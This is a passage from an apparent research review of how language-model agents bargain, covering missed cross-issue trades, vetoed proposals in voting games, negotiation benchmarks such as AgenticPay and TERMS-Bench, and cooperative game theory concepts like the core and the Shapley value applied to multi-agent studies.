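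The totals don't show this because they don't depend on the price. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another. Suppose one player sells five of them to the other.

| Green chips paid for five blue ones | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| **5** | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| **8** | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
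| **10** | $4.00 | −$0.50 | $3.50 |

A player who bargains hard, one who believes in one-for-one swaps and a buyer who overpays would each add $3.50 to the group's total. Each group in the study contained only one type of agent, so anything a GPT-4o agent gave away went to another GPT-4o agent. The same generosity could be expensive when trading with a Bayesian agent.

Making offers that others readily accept had a drawback even within the group, because GPT-4o agents often committed their chips early and then lacked the ones they needed for a better trade later. Qian and colleagues prompted the models to generate several proposals and choose between them, but this didn't improve results much for either GPT-4o or Gemini.

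### Ignorance, neglect or a taste for even splits

Agents might miss a good trade across issues for at least three reasons. They may not know what the other side cares about, they may know but not act on it, or they may prefer a division that looks even. The evidence only partly distinguishes between these explanations.

Agents miss some of this value because they don't know each other's priorities. Agents in the car sale made more efficient deals once they knew them, and GPT-4 did better in the six-party game when prompted to infer them. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a method that explicitly estimates each party's preferences from clues a language model finds in what that party says. Of the methods compared, it had the highest rate of agreements that everyone accepted (62%), and it worked better when all the agents used it than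 when only one did.

But about two thirds of the gap to the frontier remained in the car sale after both sides had seen the lists. Some of that may be because the agents still didn't know each other's exact priorities, since the lists sorted the terms into three groups without giving their weights. An agent could know that price and model were both critical to its partner without knowing which one to give up. Repeating the experiment with the full weights revealed would show how much this matters.

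The sellers' behaviour is the best evidence that agents fail to use information they have. They could see what buyers wanted and gave it to them without getting a higher price in return. It is less certain that they were unable to do better, because their instructions said "Making a deal is important!" and reminded them that almost any deal was better than none, which may have encouraged them to give way. GPT-4o's generosity with chips could have a similar source. Qian and colleagues suggest that developers train models on cooperative conversations that reward avoiding friction, though they say the causes remain unclear. If so, the problem is as much habit as reasoning, and the books and hat study suggests that rewarding a model for its own results can change such habits.

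A preference for even splits is the hardest of the three to identify. It can block trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose a green chip is worth $0.50 to both players, and a blue chip is worth $0.60 to its owner and $0.90 to the other player. The owner would lose $0.10 by swapping a blue chip for a green one, so a buyer who insists on one-for-one trades will never get it. Paying three green chips for two blue ones would give each side a gain of $0.30. In Qian and colleagues' study, however, the people favoured even swaps, while GPT-4o usually erred on the side of giving too much.

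The clearest sign that language models prefer balanced deals comes from the Colored Trails games, where nearly half of the tile contracts on asymmetric boards had each player cover the same number of squares. But the agents may have failed to see a better plan. The car sale is also inconclusive. Buyers ended up well ahead of sellers, but neither side could see the other's score, so a lopsided deal may have looked balanced to both.

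To isolate this preference, an experimenter could show both agents all the values and offer them a choice between a division that looks even and an uneven one that leaves neither worse off. In the example with the books, hat and balls, the first agent could take two books and a ball and the second the other three items, for scores of 6 and 8. Moving the last book to the first agent raises its score to 8 without lowering the second's, but leaves one agent with four items and the other with two. If the first agent knew the values and still turned the book down, it would be choosing an even-looking split over a higher score.

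## Why do agents miss agreements that would benefit everyone?

As described earlier, agents in Cosentino and colleagues' car sale made poor use of preferences they knew, and pairs on the asymmetric Colored Trails boards agreed on a price for help but then failed to exchange it. Newer experiments point to three more causes. The best supported is that agents make offers without checking who would gain from them. When one experiment supplied only that information, agreements rose sharply. There is also good evidence that agents aim for their own highest payoff without anticipating a veto. Finally, agents may settle for the first acceptable deal. Many results fit this, but most of them have other possible explanations.

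### One proposer and three votes

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had the model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each with instructions to get the best payoff for its own group. There were four plans to choose from, one of which was the fallback. A game had three steps:

1. The representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan publicly asked for a plan. This request bound nobody.
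2. The proposer, who could see every group's payoffs and the request, put one plan to a vote.
3. All three representatives voted. The plan needed three yes votes, and otherwise every group received its fallback payoff.

One game had these payoffs:

| | Proposer | Requester | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fallback** | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| **Plan the requester asked for** | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
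| **Other compromise** | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| **Plan the proposer offered** | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group 77 points. The requester voted no because it would have lost 9 points under that plan, so everyone got the fallback. Either compromise would have left all three groups better off than the fallback did.

Ali ran 60 such games with two copies of the proposer in each. Both copies received the same payoffs, the same request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. Only one copy also received the last column of the table, which counts the groups that would gain, and the voters never received it.

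The agents reached an agreement that benefited everyone in 31 of the 60 games with the counts, compared with 6 without them. In 26 games they reached such an agreement only with the counts, and in one game only without them, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In all 60 games, the representative at risk asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Across both versions, voters approved all 37 offers of such a plan, and the representative at risk vetoed the other 83 offers, each of which would have cost its group points. The proposer therefore caused every failure. Ali had screened the model beforehand and found that it could pick out its own highest payoff in 11 of 12 cases, so the proposer was not simply bad at reading payoffs.

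Even so, 31 out of 60 is only about what a proposer would achieve by choosing at random, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. Without the counts, the model did far worse than that. A proposer that always offered what the requester had asked for would have put a mutually beneficial plan to the vote in every game.

The counts may also have worked as a hint, since a proposer could succeed by choosing any plan marked 3 without thinking about how the others would vote. Ali tested the counts in binding votes with public payoffs, using only one mid-sized model for all three roles. Stronger models might not need the counts.

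### Offers that somebody was bound to reject

All 83 vetoed offers were for the plan that paid the proposer most. The copies without counts made 54 of them and the copies with counts made 29. In those 29 games, the proposer had the information that only two groups would gain and that it needed three votes, so a failure to check who gains cannot explain these offers. The proposer seems not to have predicted that a representative acting for its own group would vote against a plan that left the group worse off.

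Gambling seems unlikely to explain the proposer's choice. In the game above, the proposer would gain 36 points over its fallback if everyone accepted the 77-point plan, and 16 points if they accepted the other compromise. If the compromise was sure to pass, proposing the 77-point plan made sense only if its chance of acceptance was above 16/36, or about 44%. The vetoed plans never passed in 83 attempts.

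A selfish proposer that anticipated the votes would have chosen whichever compromise gave its own group more. When the counts were visible, the proposer chose that compromise 14 times and the requester's plan 17 times. Choosing the requester's plan is defensible because it already had a known supporter, but the proposer does not look like it was carefully maximising its own group's payoff.

An earlier study by Ali with GPT-4.1 shows when agents benefit from ignoring another party's losses. Each menu had eight plans, including one compromise that benefited everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 votes passed a new plan, each time at one group's expense. When the vote had to be unanimous among the three voters, only 2 of 24 passed a plan, and both plans were compromises. The other representatives did not help here, since none of their 24 counteroffers was the compromise.

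Ali then replayed the 12 games that had required unanimity, but told the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan and said to expect voters to support gains and oppose losses. Proposers chose the compromise in 9 games instead of 1. This suggests that predicting the votes was part of the difficulty, although Ali did not test the prediction separately from the counts, and nobody voted on the new offers.

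### A payment that could have saved the offer

Ali's rules did not allow side payments. We calculate below what a payment could have done in the example, assuming transferable utility.

| | Proposer | Requester | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fallback** | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| **Other compromise** | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| **Plan the requester asked for** | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| **Plan the proposer offered** | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
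| **Offered plan, with 10 points to the requester** | 67 | 43 | 71 | 181 |

With a payment of 10, all three groups do better than under the fallback, and the proposer does better than under either compromise. Any payment between 9 and 20 would work, because the requester gains only if it receives more than 9 points, and the proposer does better than under either compromise as long as it pays less than 20.

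The requester might hold out for the 58 points it would have received under its own plan. To match that, the proposer would have to give the requester 25 points, leaving itself with 52, one more than under the requester's plan. The third group would also get 71 points instead of 60. Because the offered plan has the highest total, a suitable payment can make it at least as good for every group as either compromise.

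The proposer's favourite plan was a reasonable starting point, but it did not compensate the one group it hurt. As in Kavner's example of five agents voting on a plan, the promise to compensate that group would have to be binding. Ali's experiment cannot show whether the model would have proposed compensation without prompting. Repeating the experiment with transfers allowed but not suggested would be a good way to test this.

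### Voters who missed that their vote was decisive

Voters can also misjudge what others will do. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) had five parties negotiate five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one party secretly wanted no deal. One or two of the four honest parties had instructions to bargain hard and concede only once the others seemed unlikely to offer more.

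The same parties played 20 consecutive games of up to 15 rounds each. Every game had between 7 and 10 possible deals that would leave all four honest parties better off than they would be with their fallbacks. In some conditions, agents scored their trust in each of the others after each game and carried the scores into the next.

By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments, whichever scoring method they used. But identifying the saboteur did not alone reliably produce more agreements. The table shows agreement rates when agents chose their own criteria for trust.

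| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No trust scores** | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| **Scores only** | 47.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| **Scores and instructions for using them** | 47.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |

The voting rule explains much of the failure. A deal could pass with one no vote but not two, and the saboteur usually voted no, so any one honest party could then block a deal. In games with two hard bargainers and trust scores, about 90% of Gemini's failures and up to 48% of Grok's included a deal that an honest party proposed and that suited all four honest parties, but that one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted down.

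That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but its reasoning showed in only 0.8% of cases that it understood the saboteur's expected no vote made its own vote decisive. Some agents instead concluded that the deal would fail whatever they did, because the saboteur would vote no.

Sarker and colleagues tested whether the problem lay in the scores or in how agents used them by giving Grok the scores it had formed without instructions and telling it how to use them. With one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method. With two, the gains were smaller and could be due to chance. Grok did less well when it got the same instructions but identical scores for everyone, so it needed both the instructions and scores that showed whom to distrust.

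These results have two limitations. Hard bargainers that rejected a decent offer early on were partly following their instructions. The study also concentrated on models with room to improve, and not every model has this problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games without any trust scores, almost never by accepting less than its fallback.

### Terms that no price can repair

In these voting games, a missed agreement left everyone with the fallback. Agents can also waste value by agreeing on poor terms. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which agents buy and sell goods, taxi rides, meals and apartment rentals. The agents negotiate price along with other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease, and each side has private values for these terms. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others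 have several of each.

Depending on the model, only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, and the average negotiation took three to seven of the 20 rounds allowed. Few of the agreements were on the Pareto frontier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached it most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. The average agreement captured between 57% and 67% of the largest possible surplus.

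The frontier is simple to find because Liu and colleagues measure everything in money. The price cancels out when the two sides' payoffs are added, and the best option for every other term is the one with the highest combined value to both sides. The sum of these values is the largest possible surplus, and an agreement counts as on the frontier if it captures at least 95% of that surplus.

Haggling over the price cannot recover the value lost through a bad choice of terms, as the folding bike example shows. As before, selling the bike creates a surplus of $60, and delivery adds $10 because it is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the owner $5.

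| | Owner's gain | Buyer's gain | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$50, no delivery** | $20 | $40 | 86% |
| **$65, no delivery** | $35 | $25 | 86% |
| **$75, with delivery** | $40 | $30 | 100% |

No price can recover that $10 if the deal leaves out delivery, but if delivery is included, the price can compensate the owner for the extra work. An agent that understood this could look for the terms with the highest combined value and use the price to share the gain. Because the contract already includes a price, which serves as a side payment, a ban on payments cannot explain the losses in AgenticPay, though it might explain those in Ali's game.

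Changing the price can make an unfair division fair. Fewer than half of Claude's agreements on the frontier also passed a fairness test, which at the frontier itself requires the worse-off side to get at least about 28% of the surplus. In the rest, the agents found good terms but set a price that left one side with too little of the surplus.

However, the distance to the frontier overstates the agents' mistakes. They had instructions to keep their preferences confidential, which makes good trades harder to find. Before each message, they also had to write down an estimate of the other side's price limit and tactics, but the template did not include which terms the other side cared about. In markets with several buyers or sellers, the benchmark compares each deal with the best one any pair could have made, so choosing the wrong partner also counts against an agent.

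Agents did much better in a simpler task. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. As in AgenticPay, the payment only divides the surplus, while the quantity determines its size. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba captured 95.4% of the possible surplus on average, and the companies' flagship models captured 98.9%.

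Both agents knew how to calculate each side's profit, and the only private information was whether the buyer faced high or low demand. The best quantity was also easy to guess. In the main experiments the retail price was exactly twice the production cost, so the best order was the buyer's average demand, as long as demand was equally likely to fall above or below it. So agents can combine a payment with the right terms when those terms are easy to find, whereas in AgenticPay they first had to discover several private preferences.

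### Stopping at an acceptable deal

The short negotiations in AgenticPay suggest that agents stop once they have a deal both can accept. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by comparing agents' deals with random ones. In 160 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts, two agents settled five issues with five options each. Each agent had its own private point values for the options and a minimum total it should accept.

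The agents agreed in 96.2% of negotiations, after about six turns on average. Li and colleagues judged the results against a random choice from the packages that met both minimums.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| **On the Pareto frontier** | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| **Share of possible joint value lost** | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| **Best option on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing** | 23.4% | 24.8% |

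The agents recovered slightly more value than chance but did no better than chance on the other two measures. The result in the last row is the most surprising, because neither side would have lost anything by choosing the best option on that issue.

This is what we would expect if agents took the first package that met their minimum, but agents that kept searching without understanding each other would also do badly. When Li and colleagues asked an agent which issues the two sides agreed on, it named the right one only 36.9% of the time. Agents also tended to assume that others shared their priorities. In one test, a model read a finished negotiation and named one party's top priority. For the same conversation, it was right 66.6% of the time when its own payoffs matched that party's and 51.6% when they were opposed. An agent that assumes its partner wants the same things has little reason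 to look for a trade.

Secrecy explains little of the loss. Agents told to describe their priorities honestly lost 19.5% of the joint value, compared with 21.6% for agents allowed to mislead, and the difference could be due to chance.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that agents ordering food for customers in a simulated market favoured early proposals. When the agents had 100 search results to consider instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. The suggested explanation is that a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, so an agent that accepts an early proposal is more likely to get a bad one. Sarker and colleagues' hard bargainers made the opposite mistake, turning down good deals while waiting for better ones.

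An agent that settles too readily can look successful if experimenters count only deals. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on haggling over a single price with a programmed counterpart. When some price would benefit both sides, every model except GPT-4o mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time. When no such price existed, the models almost never made a deal, so they did check that a deal was good for themselves. Their shares of the surplus varied much more than their deal rates. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed in 99.9% of games and got 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 99.3% and got 69%. A simple program that kept giving up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit also agreed in 99.9% of games but got only 39%.

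In a negotiation over price alone, every deal that benefits both sides is on the frontier, so an agent that concedes too quickly gives up some of its own share without reducing the total surplus. A test of such negotiations still helps to explain why agents settle. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its counterpart's price limit, urgency and attitude, yet it got only 60% of the surplus. The leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds of bargaining.

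Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents better information. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits closed only 1% of the gap to the best possible strategy, while telling it the traits themselves closed the whole gap. At least for this model, the difficulty was deciding what to do while uncertain. An uncertain agent cannot tell whether a better deal is available, and may take the one on offer because asking for more could lose that deal.

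## How do agents divide gains in groups of three or more?

When only two parties bargain, there is no deal if either refuses. In a larger group, some members may be able to make a deal without the others, so what an agent can ask for depends on how easily the rest could replace it. Cooperative game theory studies how groups can divide gains in this situation. There is little direct evidence on how language models do so. In the closest experiment, the researchers gave the agents most of the method. Related studies either rule out payments or allow only trades between two players.

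### A value for every group

The theory assigns each group S a number v(S), the total its members can secure together without anyone else's help. Together, these numbers form the game's characteristic function. The theory assumes transferable utility, so the members can split v(S) however they like.

Let N be the group of all players. A division of v(N) is in the core if it meets two conditions:

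- the shares of all the players add up to v(N);
- for every group S, the shares of its members add up to at least v(S).

If a division breaks the second condition for some group, the members could leave, produce v(S) by themselves and all end up with more.

To calculate the Shapley value, imagine that the players join one at a time and that each receives whatever they add to the group's value. Player *i*'s Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining:

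φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that does not include player *i*. |S| is the number of players in S, *n* is the number in the whole game, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before player *i*, and the second is what player *i* adds by joining them.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four conditions listed in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026). The shares add up to the whole group's value, v(N), interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of their shares in each.

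### One player whom nobody can replace

Suppose player 1 owns a right-hand glove and players 2 and 3 each own a left-hand one. A pair of gloves sells for 60, and a single glove is worthless. So player 1 and at least one other player can earn 60 together, while every other group earns 0.

| Order of joining | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 2, 3** | 0 | 60 | 0 |
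| **1, 3, 2** | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| **2, 1, 3** | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **2, 3, 1** | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **3, 1, 2** | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **3, 2, 1** | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Players 2 and 3 fare much worse under the core, which contains only the division (60, 0, 0). Players 1 and 2 can produce 60 together, so their shares must add up to at least 60, which leaves nothing for player 3. The same argument with players 1 and 3 leaves nothing for player 2.

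The split (40, 10, 10) is not stable because players 1 and 2 get 50 between them but could have 60 without player 3. Player 1 might offer player 2 a share of 15 and keep 45. Player 3 would then get nothing, so it has reason to offer a glove for 5. The two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero.

Large markets can be just as lopsided. If 100 people each owned one right-hand glove and 101 others each owned one left-hand glove, the core would still give the left-hand owners nothing. This follows from a result in *The Intermediate Set and Limiting Superdifferential for Coalition Games* (2015).

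### When any two players will do

Suppose any two of three players can produce 60, and all three together also produce 60. The players are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each of them 20. A division is in the core only if every pair gets at least 60 between them. Each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so adding up the pairs' shares gives twice the total. That sum would have to be at least 180, which means the total would have to be at least 90. The players have only 60 to divide, so the core is empty.

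*Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) gives the general version of this test, which compares v(N) with the smallest total that would satisfy every group. If all three players together could produce 90, the core would contain exactly one division, (30, 30, 30).

When the core is empty, somebody can always make a better offer. Players 1 and 2 can abandon the equal split and take 30 each. Player 3 can then offer player 1 a share of 40 and keep 20, after which player 2 can offer player 3 a split of 30 each, and so on. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) states that when the surplus is all or nothing, the core is empty unless somebody is indispensable, in which case the indispensable players get everything. This rule covers both examples.

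People can reach agreement even when the core is empty. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three people divide 12 points. Any two players could end the bargaining by agreeing on a split and holding it for ten seconds. All three players were part of 57.8% of the agreements, even though two of them could always have taken all the points. The ten-second rule matters because it keeps an excluded player from making new offers indefinitely.

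The experiment also showed how people might treat an AI system in such a group. Every participant was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller shares when they were included. People might make the same lower offers to a language model agent, even if it bargained well.

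### A fair share and a stable share

In the glove game, an agent acting for player 1 would divide the gains differently depending on whether its user asked for a "fair" or a "stable" division. Under the Shapley value, a fair division pays 10 each to players 2 and 3, even though player 1 needs only one of their gloves. A stable division, as defined by the core, pays them nothing. In the game where any pair can produce 60, a fair division is easy to find but no stable one exists. A competent agent would report this, or would ask all three players to sign a binding agreement before any two could make a separate deal.

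Even (60, 0, 0) is stable only in the core's sense, which is that no group could produce more by leaving than it receives. Players 2 and 3 can produce nothing by themselves. But if they promised each other not to sell separately, player 1 would face a single seller and might have to give up half of the 60. An agent for player 2 that treated the core as a prediction would overlook this option.

Both concepts also require information that a real agent may lack. The exact Shapley value depends on the value of every possible group, of which there are 255 for 8 players and about 4.3 billion for 32. Most of those groups will never have worked together, so someone has to estimate what they would have achieved.

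### Shapley-Coop and the escape room

Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, designed a workflow to help selfish language model agents cooperate and divide the rewards according to how much each contributed. In their simplest test, two agents are in an escape room. One has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10 points.

| | Agent at the lever | Agent at the door | Total |
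|---|---|---|---|
| **Before compensation** | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| **After a payment of 5.5** | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

The two agents can achieve equal amounts alone, so the Shapley value gives each of them 4.5 of the 9 points. Of the 5.5 points, 1 compensates for the point lost by pulling the lever, and the other 4.5 are a share of the gain from cooperation.

The problem is easier than it sounds because each agent also loses 1 point if both go to the door. An agent that expects its partner to take the door therefore loses 1 point whether or not it pulls the lever, so even a tiny payment should persuade it to pull.

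The workflow has four parts:

1. **Communication.** Agents announce their plans, propose transfers and answer proposals by filling in set phrases, one of which begins "I propose transferring".
2. **A rough estimate before acting.** Each agent considers what full cooperation could earn and whether its own action would help or harm the others. The prompt tells it to ask for payment if it would help them and to offer payment if it would harm them.
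3. **A calculation afterwards.** Each agent calls a program to work out the total reward, its own contribution and its Shapley value.
4. **Bargaining.** The agents use these figures to propose final shares and argue about them.

Hua and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 agents in the escape room. Without communication, the agents consistently failed. With ordinary negotiation, they occasionally cooperated. Adding the rough estimate made them cooperate, but the first agent to secure an agreement could get a disproportionate share. With the full workflow, they cooperated and split the points nearly equally.

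#### Four heroes and a boss

In a second test, four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. On each turn, a hero can attack, heal a teammate or taunt the boss into attacking that hero instead of the others. Attacking earns the hero 2 points and the other actions earn half a point, but a team that neglects healing and taunting is likely to lose. The team also earns a shared reward for winning quickly and keeping its heroes alive.

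At the easiest level, agents with ordinary negotiation taunted once in three fights, and the full workflow raised that to 17. Judging by damage dealt, teams with the workflow won eight of nine fights across three levels, and teams with ordinary negotiation won none.

Hua and colleagues then compared the shares that agents agreed on with "expected" shares. The table shows the average difference in percentage points, and what it would have been if every hero had received 25%.

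| Boss's health | Rough estimate only | Full workflow | 25% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2,000** | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| **2,500** | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| **3,000** | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The full workflow came closest at every level, but the heroes had contributed such similar amounts that an equal split would also have come close. At the two harder levels, an equal split would have come closer than the shares agents agreed on without the final calculation.

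The expected shares match each hero's share of the team's total damage, healing and blocked attacks, so they are not Shapley values either. A hero's Shapley value depends on what different teams could have achieved with and without that hero. If the team would have lost without a single well-timed heal, a tally of health restored would greatly understate the healer's contribution.

The formula that Hua and colleagues print for the calculation has a related problem. For every group S, it uses the same contribution, v(N) minus the value of everyone except player *i*. In the glove game, this gives (60, 0, 0), which is the core instead of the Shapley value. When any pair can produce 60, it gives each player 0, because the other two can still produce 60 without that player. In the escape room, assuming that one agent alone produces 0, it gives each agent 9, a total of 18 points when only 9 are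 available.

#### What the models worked out

Hua and colleagues' workflow gave the models the idea of paying, along with phrases for proposing transfers, the rule for who should pay whom and a program for the arithmetic. The models still had to judge whether an action helped the others, suggest amounts and reach an agreement. The escape room results suggest that DeepSeek-V3 could do this when prompted to look for the effects on its partner, but often failed to in ordinary negotiation. In the boss fights, the prompts also reminded agents to balance their own rewards against the team's success, so the prospect of payment may not fully explain the better tactics.

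The agents' arguments were less impressive in a third test, where they played six roles in a software company and divided the credit for two small programs. For one program, the programmer demanded 40%, arguing "Without me, no app exists", and the agents settled on 35%. For the other, a body mass index calculator, the chief technology officer and the programmer each got 25% of the reward. Based on the researchers' tally of work, the chief technology officer should have received at most 11.7% and the programmer at least 30.9%.

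### Choosing partners without paying them

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), agents choose their partners but cannot pay them. The study uses a hedonic game, in which players care only about who else is in their own group. Six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, sort themselves into teams to answer questions.

Each agent has separate scores for mathematics, facts and logic. A team's value is the average of its best scores in the three subjects, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × *k*^1.3, where *k* is the team's size. The members share this value equally. In each round, the agents consider whether they would rather join another team or work alone, and one of them may move. The teams are Nash-stable if no agent wants to move.

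In Coalition-of-Thought, a prompting method from Guo and colleagues, an agent lists the members' abilities, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates each team's performance, considers the coordination costs and then states a preference. Across 400 attempts per method, Coalition-of-Thought produced stable teams 73.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 41.8% when agents stated their preferences directly and 28.3% for random assignment. Stable teams were less common in larger groups, and Coalition-of-Thought's rate fell to 57.2% with ten agents.

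However, "stable" here means that the agents said they would stay, even if they had a better option. Under the study's formula, every agent would get at least 0.51 by working alone and no more than 0.20 in any pair, yet the agents formed teams of about two on average. In one case, a GPT-4 agent that was working alone joined two others because its mathematical skill complemented their knowledge of facts. Its share under the formula fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

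Guo and colleagues acknowledge that agents that consistently prefer the wrong team can still produce stability. In their experiments, stability closely followed how often an agent repeated its answer when asked the same question again. The new method raised the accuracy of the teams' answers from 0.72 to 0.81, so the agents may have been right to give teamwork more weight than the formula does.

But agents can do worse when they have to coordinate. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, compared one copy of a model that had all the information for a task with two copies that each had half and could talk to each other. The pairs usually did worse, and the weakest of the 11 models were about half as successful in pairs. An agent should therefore not assume that v(S) rises whenever another agent joins.

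An example from Guo and colleagues' appendix shows what payments could add. A strong agent and a weak one can work apart or together.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apart** | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| **Together, with equal shares** | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| **Apart, with 0.10 paid to the weak agent** | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.10 |

The weak agent wants to join the strong one when they are apart, and the strong agent wants to leave when they are together, so no arrangement is stable. But if the strong agent could make a binding promise to pay the weak agent 0.10 to stay away, both would do better than they would together, and neither would want to change. The strong agent would do even better under a rule that let it refuse new partners.

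### Trading, producing and bidding

Feng, Chen and He (2026), in *SidConArena*, tested agents in a more realistic economy, which they adapted from the board game Sidereal Confluence. Several players with different abilities each try to finish with the most valuable holdings. Every turn has three phases:

1. Players negotiate in plain language and make binding trades. No player starts with enough of the right resources to use all of its production capacity, so trade can increase what the group produces.
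2. Players turn resources into others, for example three units of Energy into one of Hypertech.
3. Players make sealed bids for colonies and technologies that will help them in later turns. They bid with a resource called Ships. Higher bidders choose first, and they pay their full bids.

In the first set of games, called self-play, one model controlled every player. Different models then played each other in a tournament of 20 games. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash created the most value in self-play, and GPT-4o mini did much worse. GLM-4.7 also did badly despite being fairly recent. The tournament ranking was similar but not identical, since a model that creates a lot of value with copies of itself may still accept poor terms from others.

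The agents nearly always made valid moves, but they often misjudged the value of what they traded. The rules listed a Ship as worth about 1 point. GPT-4o mini gave resources worth 3 for one and considered this highly favourable, while Claude Opus 4 advertised an offer of 2 as fair. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models relied on general associations with ships and scarcity instead of the listed values. Some of these terms may have been sensible, because an extra Ship can win an auction. In another supposed error, DeepSeek-V3.2 made a profit by trading away a Ship for resources worth 2.

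Agents bargained passively too. In one game, an agent held a scarce unit of Hypertech that several others wanted, much as player 1 held the only right-hand glove. It accepted the first reasonable offer without asking a second buyer for a better price. The agent got a smaller share as a result, and if the second buyer had more use for the Hypertech, the group's total was smaller too. Agents also tended to save resources when they should have invested early in production.

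SidConArena includes payments, since players can add any resource to a trade. But it doesn't allow conditional agreements or deferred compensation, so a player cannot borrow resources now in return for a share of what those resources produce. The players also don't negotiate how to divide the output of a whole group.

### What a direct test would look like

Other work doesn't show how agents divide gains in groups of three or more. Ali's three representatives voted on fixed plans, *CoopEval*'s contracts applied the same numbers to all three players in its public goods game, and each trade in Qian and colleagues' chip game involved only two of the three players. *Compositional RL* (2026) estimates how much each model contributes to a team, but the models don't bargain over the result. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes but does not run an experiment in which three agents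 divide five tasks under a fairness condition.

The two 60-point games would make a simple test. An experimenter could tell three agents what every group can produce and let them exchange binding offers. Agents that always split equally would choose (20, 20, 20) in both games. Agents that followed the Shapley value would give player 1 a share of 40 in the glove game and 20 in the other. A player 1 that understood its bargaining position would make the two glove sellers compete for a deal and get more than 40. The experimenter could also ask each agent for a stable division of the second game, which has none.

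## Do stronger models and training improve these skills?

Many of the failures described so far come from small or older models, and some disappear as models improve. Stronger models waste less of the surplus and rarely accept deals that lose them money. They also tend to take more from weaker partners, so a stronger agent on one side can leave the other side worse off. It is less clear whether a stronger agent would think of offering compensation, because most of this evidence comes from negotiations that already include a price.

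### A larger surplus, divided less evenly

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had more than 30 models play over 5,000 games in which they divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided together how to spend a shared budget. The researchers measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers. More capable models obtained more joint value and also took more from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of today's leading models.

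A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), measures exploitation by comparing an agent's payoff with a fair share. For items and treaties, the fair share comes from the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallback payoffs. For the budget game, it comes from Lindahl cost sharing, where people pay for a shared project in proportion to its value to them.

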